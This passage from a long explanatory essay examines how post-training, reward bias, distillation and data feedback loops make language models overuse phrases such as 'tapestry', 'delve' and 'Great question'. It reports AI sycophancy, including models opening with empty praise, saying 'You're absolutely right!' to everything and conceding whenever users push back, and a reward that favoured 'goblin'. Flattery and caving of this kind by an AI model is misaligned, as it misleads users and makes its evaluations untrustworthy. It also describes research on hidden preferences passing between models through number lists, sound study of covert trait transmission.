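| Effective number of options | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Sharpening makes the most likely option even likelier and keeps the options in the same order, while bias can make the least likely option the most likely. The effective number of options falls to 2.5 in both cases, so a measure of variety can't distinguish them.

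Convergence means that models from different companies give similar answers. Models can converge without collapsing. If two models both split their answers 40/35/25 among the same three openings, they match, but neither has lost any variety. Conversely, if one model always uses opening A and another always uses B, both have collapsed without converging. Convergence could explain tics that many models share, but not those that distinguish one model from another.

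### Do raters favor familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace sharpening to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it as more truthful. Raters with this tendency will favor the more typical of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, π₀, and write the reward as

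r = r_true + α ln π₀

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty, the new term contributes a factor of e^(α ln π₀ / β), which equals π₀^(α/β). The result is

new probability ∝ π₀^γ × e^(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the sharpening changes their relative probabilities. An α of 0.57 and a β of 0.19 would give the fourth power used in the example.

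To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. For each standard deviation of difference in typicality, the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. In a second check, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs from four preference datasets. GPT-4 labeled one of those datasets, so the results from that dataset aren't evidence about human taste.

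The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favor typical answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a garbled sentence is both less probable and less helpful.

The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With an α of 0.57, a β of 0.1 and 200 tokens, that is about 1.03, compared with 6.7 in the original formula. Typical answers would still gain, because an advantage of 1.42 to 1 grows to about 33 to 1 at that β. But the starting probabilities of two long answers can differ by far more than that, so this bias alone would probably not make a model collapse onto its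 most likely answer.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, and each time it told the same one, about a coffee that got mugged. Their remedy, called verbalized sampling, is to ask for five jokes "with their corresponding probabilities". The most likely set of five jokes contains several different ones, even though the most likely single joke is always the same.

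They scored the variety of meaning among the answers to each prompt, averaged over a range of models. A higher score means more variety.

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but the plain list alone produced 59% to 89% of that gain. For stories, human judges rated the plain list barely more varied than single answers, so by their ratings the probabilities mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all possible answers, and sometimes worse.

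The remedy shows that much of the lost variety is still available in the model. This fits sharpening, which makes unlikely answers rarer without removing them. But a bias toward the mugged coffee joke would also leave the other jokes in place, so the remedy's success doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the problem. The scores also compare meaning, so five jokes with different punchlines could score as varied and still share a stock phrase.

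### Which training stage loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the versions of Olmo 3 released after each stage of post-training on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
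|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think learned to reason by imitating about 2.3 million examples from only two other models. Instruct started from the SFT version of Think and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. So the stage at which variety disappears seems to depend on the training data as well as the method.

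These results count against typicality bias as the main cause, because Think lost most of its variety before it trained on any comparisons. Raters could still have contributed indirectly, if preference training had already reduced variety in the two models that Think imitated. Either way, imitation was enough to make Think's output less varied.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When only correct answers were compared, 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

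The loss was mostly in variety of meaning, and variety of wording held steady or increased. For short stories, Think's meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If tics were simply a by-product of mode collapse, one would expect wording to become less varied too. However, the comparison may favor post-trained models, because base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which lowers their wording score. The wording score also compares answers to the same prompt, so it could miss a phrase that appears once in every answer to different prompts.

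By contrast, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* finds less variety of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, in newer, instruction-tuned models than in older ones without such tuning. It uses *New York Times* articles as a reference for both groups. Because the groups differ in age as well as in tuning, comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### How far "tapestry" had to rise

Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model is more informative. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human texts from several genres and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with what the human authors had written next.

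The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o departed from those rates in similar ways, toward dense prose full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models had no comparable recurring words. Their most overused words included "bananas" and "Deborah", and "Deborah" ranked high largely because one text repeated it 308 times. Since OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, only the Llama results tie the change directly to post-training.

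Sharpening can produce a rise close to 155-fold when its effect compounds over the words of a phrase. The effect on a single word is much smaller. If "tapestry" was already the most likely word after "a rich", with a probability of 30%, sharpening could raise it to at most 100%, a factor of 3.3. But suppose a phrase has five words, each the most likely choice at its point with a probability of 35%. If sharpening raises each probability to 95%, the whole phrase becomes about 147 times as common. Sharpening can therefore make a rare phrase much more common, provided that each of its words was already the most likely choice.

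Lost variety may more simply explain the repetition of an expression that was already common. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models relied on repeated phrases more than people did, with "one of the most" appearing 2,787 times in model text and 870 times in a large human corpus. The phrase is also a cliché in human writing, so a model could come to repeat it by favoring what people already write often.

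### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for lost variety within and between models. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' prompts. They then used software to represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and to score pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

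In 79% of cases, answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some of the wording was identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores look more striking than they should. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a point of reference, though their current text says this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between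 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which seemed to produce two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, with a long tail of other images. Sharpening would produce this pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in reply to this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts but did not use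 the submissions, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of convergence open. Companies train on much of the same web text, so their base models probably share many of their most likely answers, and sharpening would make all the models favor those answers. Training models on each other's output could have a similar effect. Reward models may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward model scores matched the ratings less closely when people considered answers about equally good. In those cases, an arbitrary difference in score can lead training to favor one answer. That would be bias, even if the result looks like a general loss of variety.

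However, models can converge on ideas and still express them differently, as Druck's tells show. Using only grammatical and stylistic features, Reinhart and colleagues could tell which of six models wrote a text, or whether a person did, with 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. If every company sharpened the same starting distribution by the same amount, their models would all have the same tics. Differences in style between models must therefore come from different starting distributions, different amounts of sharpening or different biases.

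### Styles that accompany correct answers

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming often uses verifiable rewards. No rater's taste enters these automatic checks, but they can still select a style. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, treat an answer as a style combined with a line of reasoning, and derive the effect of ideal training with a KL penalty:

new share of a style ∝ starting share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

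Here μ is the probability that the starting model solves the problem when it writes in that style. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it opens with "Let's work through this carefully" and 50% of the time otherwise. Training will then favor the opening, even though the checker doesn't score it. This can happen even if the words don't improve the reasoning and only tend to accompany reasoning that works.

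In this formula, the effect is modest. When β is small, the ratio of the two factors is close to 0.6/0.5, so two styles that start out equally common end up at about 55% and 45%. Once ideal training has made the answers correct in both styles, switching styles gains nothing.

In real training, a model's style may be easier to change than its reasoning is to improve. In the extreme case, the success rate within each style stays fixed, and training can only change how often the model uses each style. The average reward for a style is then μ, and the odds of the careful opening rise by a factor of e^((0.6 − 0.5)/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.1 and 148 when β is 0.02. A phrase that accompanies correct answers without causing them could become a habit in this way.

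Oh and colleagues tested whether training for correct answers makes a model worse at adopting a persona. They trained copies of one model on mathematics problems and scored how well each stayed in character. Training with verifiable rewards lowered the score slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, but the score rose to 3.41 when the training prompts included a variety of personas. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate the standard solutions, lowered the score much more, to 2.53. The scores don't show whether any particular phrase became more common.

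The Olmo results offer some support for an effect on wording. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made the wording less varied on nearly all tasks, even though Think's answers became slightly more varied in meaning. This suggests that training standardized how answers were presented, which could include the use of stock phrases.

### Was the phrase already the likeliest choice?

Sharpening and bias make different predictions about the odds of a phrase against an alternative in the same context:

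- Sharpening: ln(new odds) = γ × ln(old odds)
- Bias: ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + δ

Sharpening raises a phrase's odds against an alternative in contexts where the phrase was already more likely, and lowers them where it was less likely. A uniform bias toward the phrase multiplies those odds by the same factor in every context. A researcher with the base and post-trained versions of a model could measure the odds in several hundred contexts and plot the post-trained odds against the base odds on log scales. A slope steeper than 1 would suggest sharpening, and a line shifted upward would suggest bias. The cause of a shift would still be unclear, because example answers in SFT can make a phrase more common just as a reward can.

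Boggia's counts of "not X but Y" are a rough version of this test, with human rates in place of a base model's. Under simple sharpening, the models' excess over human rates should be largest where people use the construction most. People used it more in argumentative essays than in speeches, but the Claude models' excess was much larger in speeches. This is only weak evidence against uniform sharpening, because the samples were small and the counting program was unreliable. Boggia suspects that promotional web text and RLHF are responsible, but acknowledges that measurements without a base model can't establish the cause.

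Sharpening explains "Great question" more plausibly than it explains the other two phrases considered here. Answers have a limited number of conventional openings, and this may be one of the most common. Measuring its share of openings at each saved stage of training would settle the question. If the SFT copy already used it more than any other opening, sharpening could explain any further increase. If most of that copy's answers went straight to the point, something else must have made the phrase more common. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that language models acting as judges are a more likely cause than human raters.

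The test has to cover complete answers because the formula for ideal training applies to whole answers, not to their opening words. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "Great question" and divide evenly among 100 different continuations, while the other 40% consist of four direct answers at 10% each. Squaring the probabilities cuts the share of "Great question" from 60% to about 8%, because each answer containing it had a probability of only 0.6%. The most common opening can therefore become less common when training sharpens whole answers.

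Overall rates don't settle whether bias or sharpening explains "nuanced". The 84-fold rise that Juzek and Ward found between Llama 3.2's Base and Instruct versions looks like bias, but "nuanced" may already have been Base's first choice after "a more" in a sentence about understanding. Both versions are public, so anyone could check how Base ranks the word in the places where Instruct used it. That check alone would be skewed toward sharpening, because Instruct's own earlier words might have led up to "nuanced". A fairer test would also start both versions from human text and compare their choices at each step leading to the word.

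"Goblin" is the clearest case for bias. In an explanation of an insurance contract, the likeliest word for a hidden exclusion is surely something like "trap". If "goblin" started with odds of 1 to 50 against "trap", sharpening that raised the odds to the fourth power would reduce them to about 1 to 6 million. Sharpening alone should have removed goblins from such explanations. OpenAI also found a reward that favored them. But when a user asks for a creature whose name starts with "G", "goblin" is an obvious answer, so sharpening could explain why GPT-5.2 gave it in five of ten tests. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare the word's odds in both settings before and after post-training, using base models that it hasn't released.

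## Data feedback loops: when model output becomes training data

Rewards and a loss of variety can produce a tic during the training of a single model. A data feedback loop can then carry the tic into later models. Model output can reach training data by four routes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | How a phrase travels | Evidence that it carries tics |
|---|---|---|
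| Reused rollouts | A developer trains on answers that its own models wrote | One documented case, in which OpenAI inferred the loop |
| Distillation | A developer trains on answers from another model | Experiments show that a model's style carries over |
| Web text | People publish model output, and developers collect it for the next base model | Plausible only |
| Human adoption | People pick up a phrase and use it in text that models later train on | Good evidence that people adopt words, none that the words return to models |

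### A simple model of the loop

Suppose each new model trains on a mixture of human and model text. Let h be the rate at which people use a phrase and s the share of the mixture that models wrote. Let a be the amplification per round, the factor by which the phrase becomes more or less common when a model learns from model text. Then

next rate = (1 − s)h + s × a × (current rate)

If s × a is below 1, the rate settles at

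(1 − s)h / (1 − s × a)

When s is 0.5 and a is 1.5, the phrase settles at twice the human rate. If it starts at the human rate, it reaches 1.25 times that rate after one round and about 1.8 times after five. If a is 2.2 instead, s × a is 1.1 and the rate grows without limit, passing ten times the human rate in the tenth round. The table gives the settled rate as a multiple of the human rate.

| Amplification per round | 10% model text | 50% model text | 90% model text |
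|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 2 | No limit |
| 2.2 | 1.15 | No limit | No limit |

When a is 1, the phrase returns to the human rate as long as the mixture contains any human text. If the mixture is half human text and half model text, a phrase at ten times the human rate would fall to 5.5 times after one round, then to 3.3 and 2.1 over the next two. Copying alone therefore makes a tic less frequent, and a loop can sustain one only if something favors the phrase in every round.

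The share of model text, s, also depends on the stage of training. Developers may fine-tune a model almost entirely on model-written examples, so s is close to 1 and there is little human text to lower the rate. Amplification of 1.1 per round would then double the rate in about seven.

The formula puts no ceiling on growth, though a phrase can't open more than 100% of answers. It also ignores context, chance, and changes in people's behavior. Amplification probably falls once raters or developers notice a phrase, and the human rate changes if people start using or avoiding it. The formula applies amplification only to the model-written share of the text, whereas preference optimization acts on everything the base model has learned. If post-training multiplies the rate in the whole mixture by 1.5, the phrase settles at three times the human rate instead of twice.

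### Imitation and selection

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this loop amplifies traits in small and medium-sized open models. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first trained a model to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. They then had the model answer questions about personal dilemmas, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each generation showed the trait.

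With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the mystical tone stayed about as strong, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds. With a few dozen answers, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but when it had trained on 26, the optimism almost disappeared by the sixth round. Repeating the 24-example run with new random choices never reproduced the growth.

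Roe and colleagues also trained base models on free-form documents, which is closer to what happens when model text on the web enters pretraining. They counted a trait as amplified if its score had risen by at least 15 points out of 100 at the fourth round or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs. When traits did grow, the writing usually became incoherent, and one superstitious model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

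The goblin models that Zhao and colleagues trained fit the same pattern. Every answer they learned from contained the word, but many of the answers they wrote did not, so imitation gave an amplification below 1.

In another experiment, Roe and colleagues got a different result by repeating preference training with DPO, starting each round from the previous round's model. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newer version better. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale, and the answers often remained coherent. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly stopped.

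One answer from the DPO runs on mystical tone is full of corrections like "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Average sentence length in that run had fallen sharply by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues did not count the construction, so this answer only suggests that repeated preference training can make a tic more frequent. Their scores measure broad traits, with 12 questions each, and their training sets were tiny compared with commercial ones. They also cite a study by other researchers that found amplification without preference training. The political slant of GPT-2, a much older model, grew as it was trained on its own articles.

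These results bear on OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, which relied partly on finding creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. Training on those examples could have preserved the habit or passed it to a new model. The loop probably also needed the reward to make goblins more common. The reward had already raised the share of goblin answers among the rollouts that OpenAI reused.

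Users can also act as a selector, since they don't publish model output at random. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) treats the choice of what to share as a hidden reward, so repeated retraining moves a model toward what people like. Suppose people are 10% more likely to publish an answer if it contains a certain rare phrase. The phrase is then about 1.1 times as common in published model output as in everything the model writes. If half the training text comes from models and half from humans, the phrase settles only 11% above the human rate. It would grow without limit only if models wrote more than 91% of the text.

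*The Alignment Game* (2025) adds a second selector, the model's owner, whose preferences may conflict with the public's. This would happen if a developer filtered "delve" out of its data while users kept sharing answers that contained it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that selection by people with differing tastes can preserve variety, and tests the idea on image models and on GPT-2 with conflicting preferences about length. None of these three papers measures a verbal tic, but they help explain why a loop could spread one phrase but not another.

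### Distillation and family trees

The evidence is strongest for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Sun and colleagues trained two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT conversations, and afterwards a classifier could barely distinguish their outputs. But commercial models usually go through several more stages of training after distillation, and those stages might remove the copied style.

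*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. Its method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "a rich tapestry" becomes article, adjective, noun. It counts sequences of three to five of these labels and discards those that all the candidate teachers use at similar rates. It then compares the suspect model with each candidate's average profile and corrects for how much the candidates resemble one another.

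The main test used two small Qwen models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by training on its answers, and 12 public models that other groups had developed from those two. Ten of the 12 had gone through further training without any new R1 answers. SCOUT picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all 12 models, with both mathematical and conversational prompts. It did not pick R1 for the two Qwen base models, which had not yet been distilled. Jang and colleagues also followed 13 other published training histories and found that the teacher's patterns appeared right after distillation and were still detectable at every later stage, including preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

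This shows that a grammatical signature can pass to another model and last, though it doesn't quite show the same for a named tic. "Not X but Y" is partly a grammatical pattern and might contribute to the match, but SCOUT can't distinguish "delve" from "look".

Samuel Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* draws family trees of models from the expressions they overuse. One version uses software that biologists use to reconstruct how species are related. *Antislop*, of which Paech is the first author, explains how to build such a tree. The method lists the 120 words and 80 two- or three-word phrases that each model overuses most in fiction, counting only those that appear in answers to at least three prompts. It then places models with similar rankings on neighboring branches. Models from the same company tend to cluster together, as one would expect if they share training data.

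Such a tree shows resemblance, and resemblance can have causes other than copying:

- Some expressions are common to nearly all models. "Flickered" was on the lists of 66 of the 67 models in *Antislop*, and a phrase matching "voice barely above a whisper" was on 46. Sharing them says almost nothing about which model trained on which.
- Two models may have learned a phrase from the same source, such as online fiction, a public set of example answers or a judge model that both developers used.
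- A clustering program produces a tree whatever the data look like, and each branch has one parent. Dream-7B, a model that Jang and colleagues examined, had trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it showed traces of both.

*Antislop* illustrates the difference between resemblance and descent. Its tree includes a version of Google's Gemma that the researchers had retrained to avoid Gemma's overused expressions. That version was closer to the human authors than any other model was, even though it was descended from Gemma.

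Scholars of medieval manuscripts face a similar problem, and they give more weight to an odd mistake that two copies share than to the words that all copies share. Similarly, a rare phrase found in only two models would be better evidence of copying than "flickered". The direction of copying would still be uncertain without release dates, training records or an earlier version of one of the models that lacks the phrase.

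*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that patterns in parts of speech identified a student model's teacher well above chance, while measuring how similar their answers were did not identify it reliably. Jang and colleagues warn against treating even their more accurate method as conclusive. Adding close relatives of the true teacher to the candidates made exact identification much harder, and in some tests further supervised fine-tuning made an earlier teacher impossible to recover. So failing to find a teacher's patterns doesn't prove that a developer never used that teacher's answers.

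### Preferences that pass without the words

Distillation can also transmit a preference through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, only on the outputs in the correct number format. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes took on the teacher's preference and produced answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it depended on the animal.

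The number lists carry the preference because the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. When the researchers excluded those positions from training, the transfer mostly disappeared. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns to reproduce the shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's internal activity.

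Subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student start from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it can cross between models if the questions cover a wide enough range. It may also depend on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model's weights. In the experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect vanished when training changed all the weights. Other researchers who also found the effect only with LoRA-style training consider this dependence part of how it works rather than an artifact.

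*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also points out that earlier tests couldn't show whether the student model had come to like owls or whether owls merely came to mind more easily. The second would be enough to produce a verbal tic, since a model can overuse "goblin" without liking goblins.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a preference grows when the training step is repeated. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and followed each through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The three initial models mentioned owls in every answer to questions that asked for an animal. The average share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model, before any of this training,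 mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

After the large initial drop, the rate fell by about 10% per generation, an amplification of 0.9. Even this figure may overstate how well the preference survives, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because they produced many usable numbers. The preference also depended on the system prompt. Without Qwen's default prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity was still shifted toward the teachers'.

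In reinforcement learning, a preference can pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The judge was the student's own original model with an added preference for one animal, and the student received no text written by the judge. Kim and Choi compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal. They repeated this comparison in 48 combinations of student, type of list, pair of animals and method of giving the judge its preference.

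In 17 of the 48, the student's preference moved detectably toward its judge's animal. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the twins, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. With a judge from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

In their scores, judges favored syllables with letters from their animal's name, and for number lists, each animal went with a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers. Telling the judge to hate the animal still produced transfer in three of six combinations, and mentioning it neutrally did so in two, so having the word in the judge's prompt was sometimes enough to cause transfer.

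By analogy, a judge model whose prompt describes a playful persona might pass on some of the persona's associations even when the answers it scores have nothing to do with them. But this is a weak way to spread tics, and ordinary ones can be explained without a hidden signal. A judge that scores answers higher when they contain "goblin" can spread the word directly, and a model trained on answers full of "underscore" can learn the word from those answers.

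### Model text on the web

Chatbot writing on the web cannot have started the first famous tics, because ChatGPT-3.5 overused "delve" when the text available for training contained very little of it. Model output published since then may have strengthened the habits of later models.

Newer models show little sign of a feedback loop through the web. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" less often than human writers do, whereas a strong loop would be expected to make it use them more than ChatGPT did. But post-training may have hidden an increase in the base model, so testing finished assistants can't show how strong the loop is. A proper test would compare base models trained on text from before and after 2022, and count how often each uses the tics of the assistants released between them. The document experiments by Roe and colleagues are the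 nearest substitute, and they suggest that a habit would more often hold steady or fade than grow.

Much of the concern about training on model output goes back to the theory of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that models lose quality and variety when each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. Part of the reason is chance. If a rare phrase can be expected to appear twice in a training set written by the previous model, there is still about a 14% chance that it won't appear at all. A new model trained only on that set can't recover the phrase, so rare expressions drop out over many generations.

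Chance alone doesn't favor any particular phrase, though. On average, it leaves a phrase's frequency unchanged, which is an amplification of 1 in the loop formula. Model collapse could make a model's phrasing less varied, but it doesn't explain why "delve" in particular would remain.

Later work also narrowed the conditions under which collapse occurs. Roe and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and one by Dohmatob and colleagues, which found that keeping real data in the mixture can prevent it. Other researchers have found that models can improve by training on their own output under certain conditions. The original theory describes what happens when model output replaces human text and nobody selects which output to keep, but developers don't consistently train models this way. Selection is probably the greater concern for tics, because it can favor the same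 phrase round after round.

### People who talk like chatbots

Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) describes Sara Wimmercranz, a Swedish investor who told colleagues at the start of a meeting that it was not just a morning catch-up but a reset, then recognized the phrasing as typical of chatbots. The article also describes a recruiter who edits messages he wrote himself because they sound like a chatbot. If such habits spread, human text would bring tics back into training data even if developers removed every machine-written page.

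In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in speech, where people can't paste in an answer. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, from 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favored, they built a comparison from words that it neither favored nor avoided, weighted so that their combined frequency tracked the favored word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

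In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, with none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. Yakura and colleagues found no such shift when they repeated the analysis using various earlier months as the release date.

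Use of "delve" then fell. In the six months to April 2026, when the data end, it was 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, while newer models also used it less. Both happened around the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less mockery, remained elevated.

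An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can change people's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

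Because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But "mug" is a word people already use, and the test came only minutes after the game, so the experiment doesn't show that people take up phrases like "it's worth noting" or keep using them for months. The podcast data cover real tics and a longer period, but can't show which speakers had used ChatGPT and which had picked up the words from other people.

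Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data, which means that h in the loop formula changes. The podcast figures suggest that it changes only a little. By Juzek and Ward's counts, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" roughly 600 times as often as PubMed abstracts did, while the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" rose by 44%. People therefore took up less than 0.1% of the model's excess, though this figure is rough because it compares abstracts with podcasts. If people took up the same fraction of the excess for a phrase with s at 0.5 and a at 1.5, the phrase would still settle at almost exactly twice the original human rate.

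Avoidance could have a larger effect. If people used the phrase 35% less than before, as they did with "delve" in the general podcast sample, the same formula would bring the model down to 1.3 times the original rate. Nobody has yet traced a word from a chatbot into human speech or writing and back into a later model, so these figures are only estimates of what would happen if a word did make that full circuit.

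## Why readers take stock phrases as insincere

People who object to "underscore" or "it's worth noting" mostly find the words tiresome. Many who object to "Great question" or "You're absolutely right" also call the model insincere. OpenAI similarly described the answers from its GPT-4o update as "overly supportive but disingenuous" when it withdrew the update.

Readers who call a model's praise insincere may mean that it carries no information, that the model doesn't mean it, or that the model is trying to please. Anyone can test the first claim by counting how often the praise appears in different contexts. The other two depend on whether a model has beliefs, feelings or aims.

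### What users object to

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025. They paraphrased users' comments to protect their identities. Two users complained that ChatGPT's praise or agreement gave them no useful information. One, a programmer who just wanted answers, said that ChatGPT always opened with praise, such as saying that a question about React, a tool for building web pages, separated real understanding from mere knowledge. The other couldn't trust ChatGPT's evaluations because it conceded whenever they pushed back, even though they weren't always right.

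Other users in the sample complained about flattery meant to please, which they thought the company had designed to keep people using the product. In *Claude Code – how much hype, how much true wizardry?*, a thread on a forum for Python programmers, one person objected to software that acts like more than a tool: "My linter doesn't compliment me and my screwdriver never sings my praises." (A linter is a program that checks code for mistakes.) Someone replied that they thought of the model as a collaborator, and that anyone who didn't want praise could tell it so.

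In the bug report described earlier, Claude Code 1.0.51 answered "Yes please" with "You're absolutely right!" According to *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything*, the phrase recurred in a significant portion of replies. The users who found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar had a different objection. A model that addresses a stranger like an old friend may not say anything false, but its tone assumes a relationship that doesn't exist.

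Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings toward sycophancy or related behavior, while about 9.5% voiced serious concern about sycophancy. These figures are rough because the researchers matched lists of words and had selected the posts by searching for the subject. Many of the people who valued validation were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. One self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for acknowledging how much courage it takes to seek help.

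### What it would take to mean it

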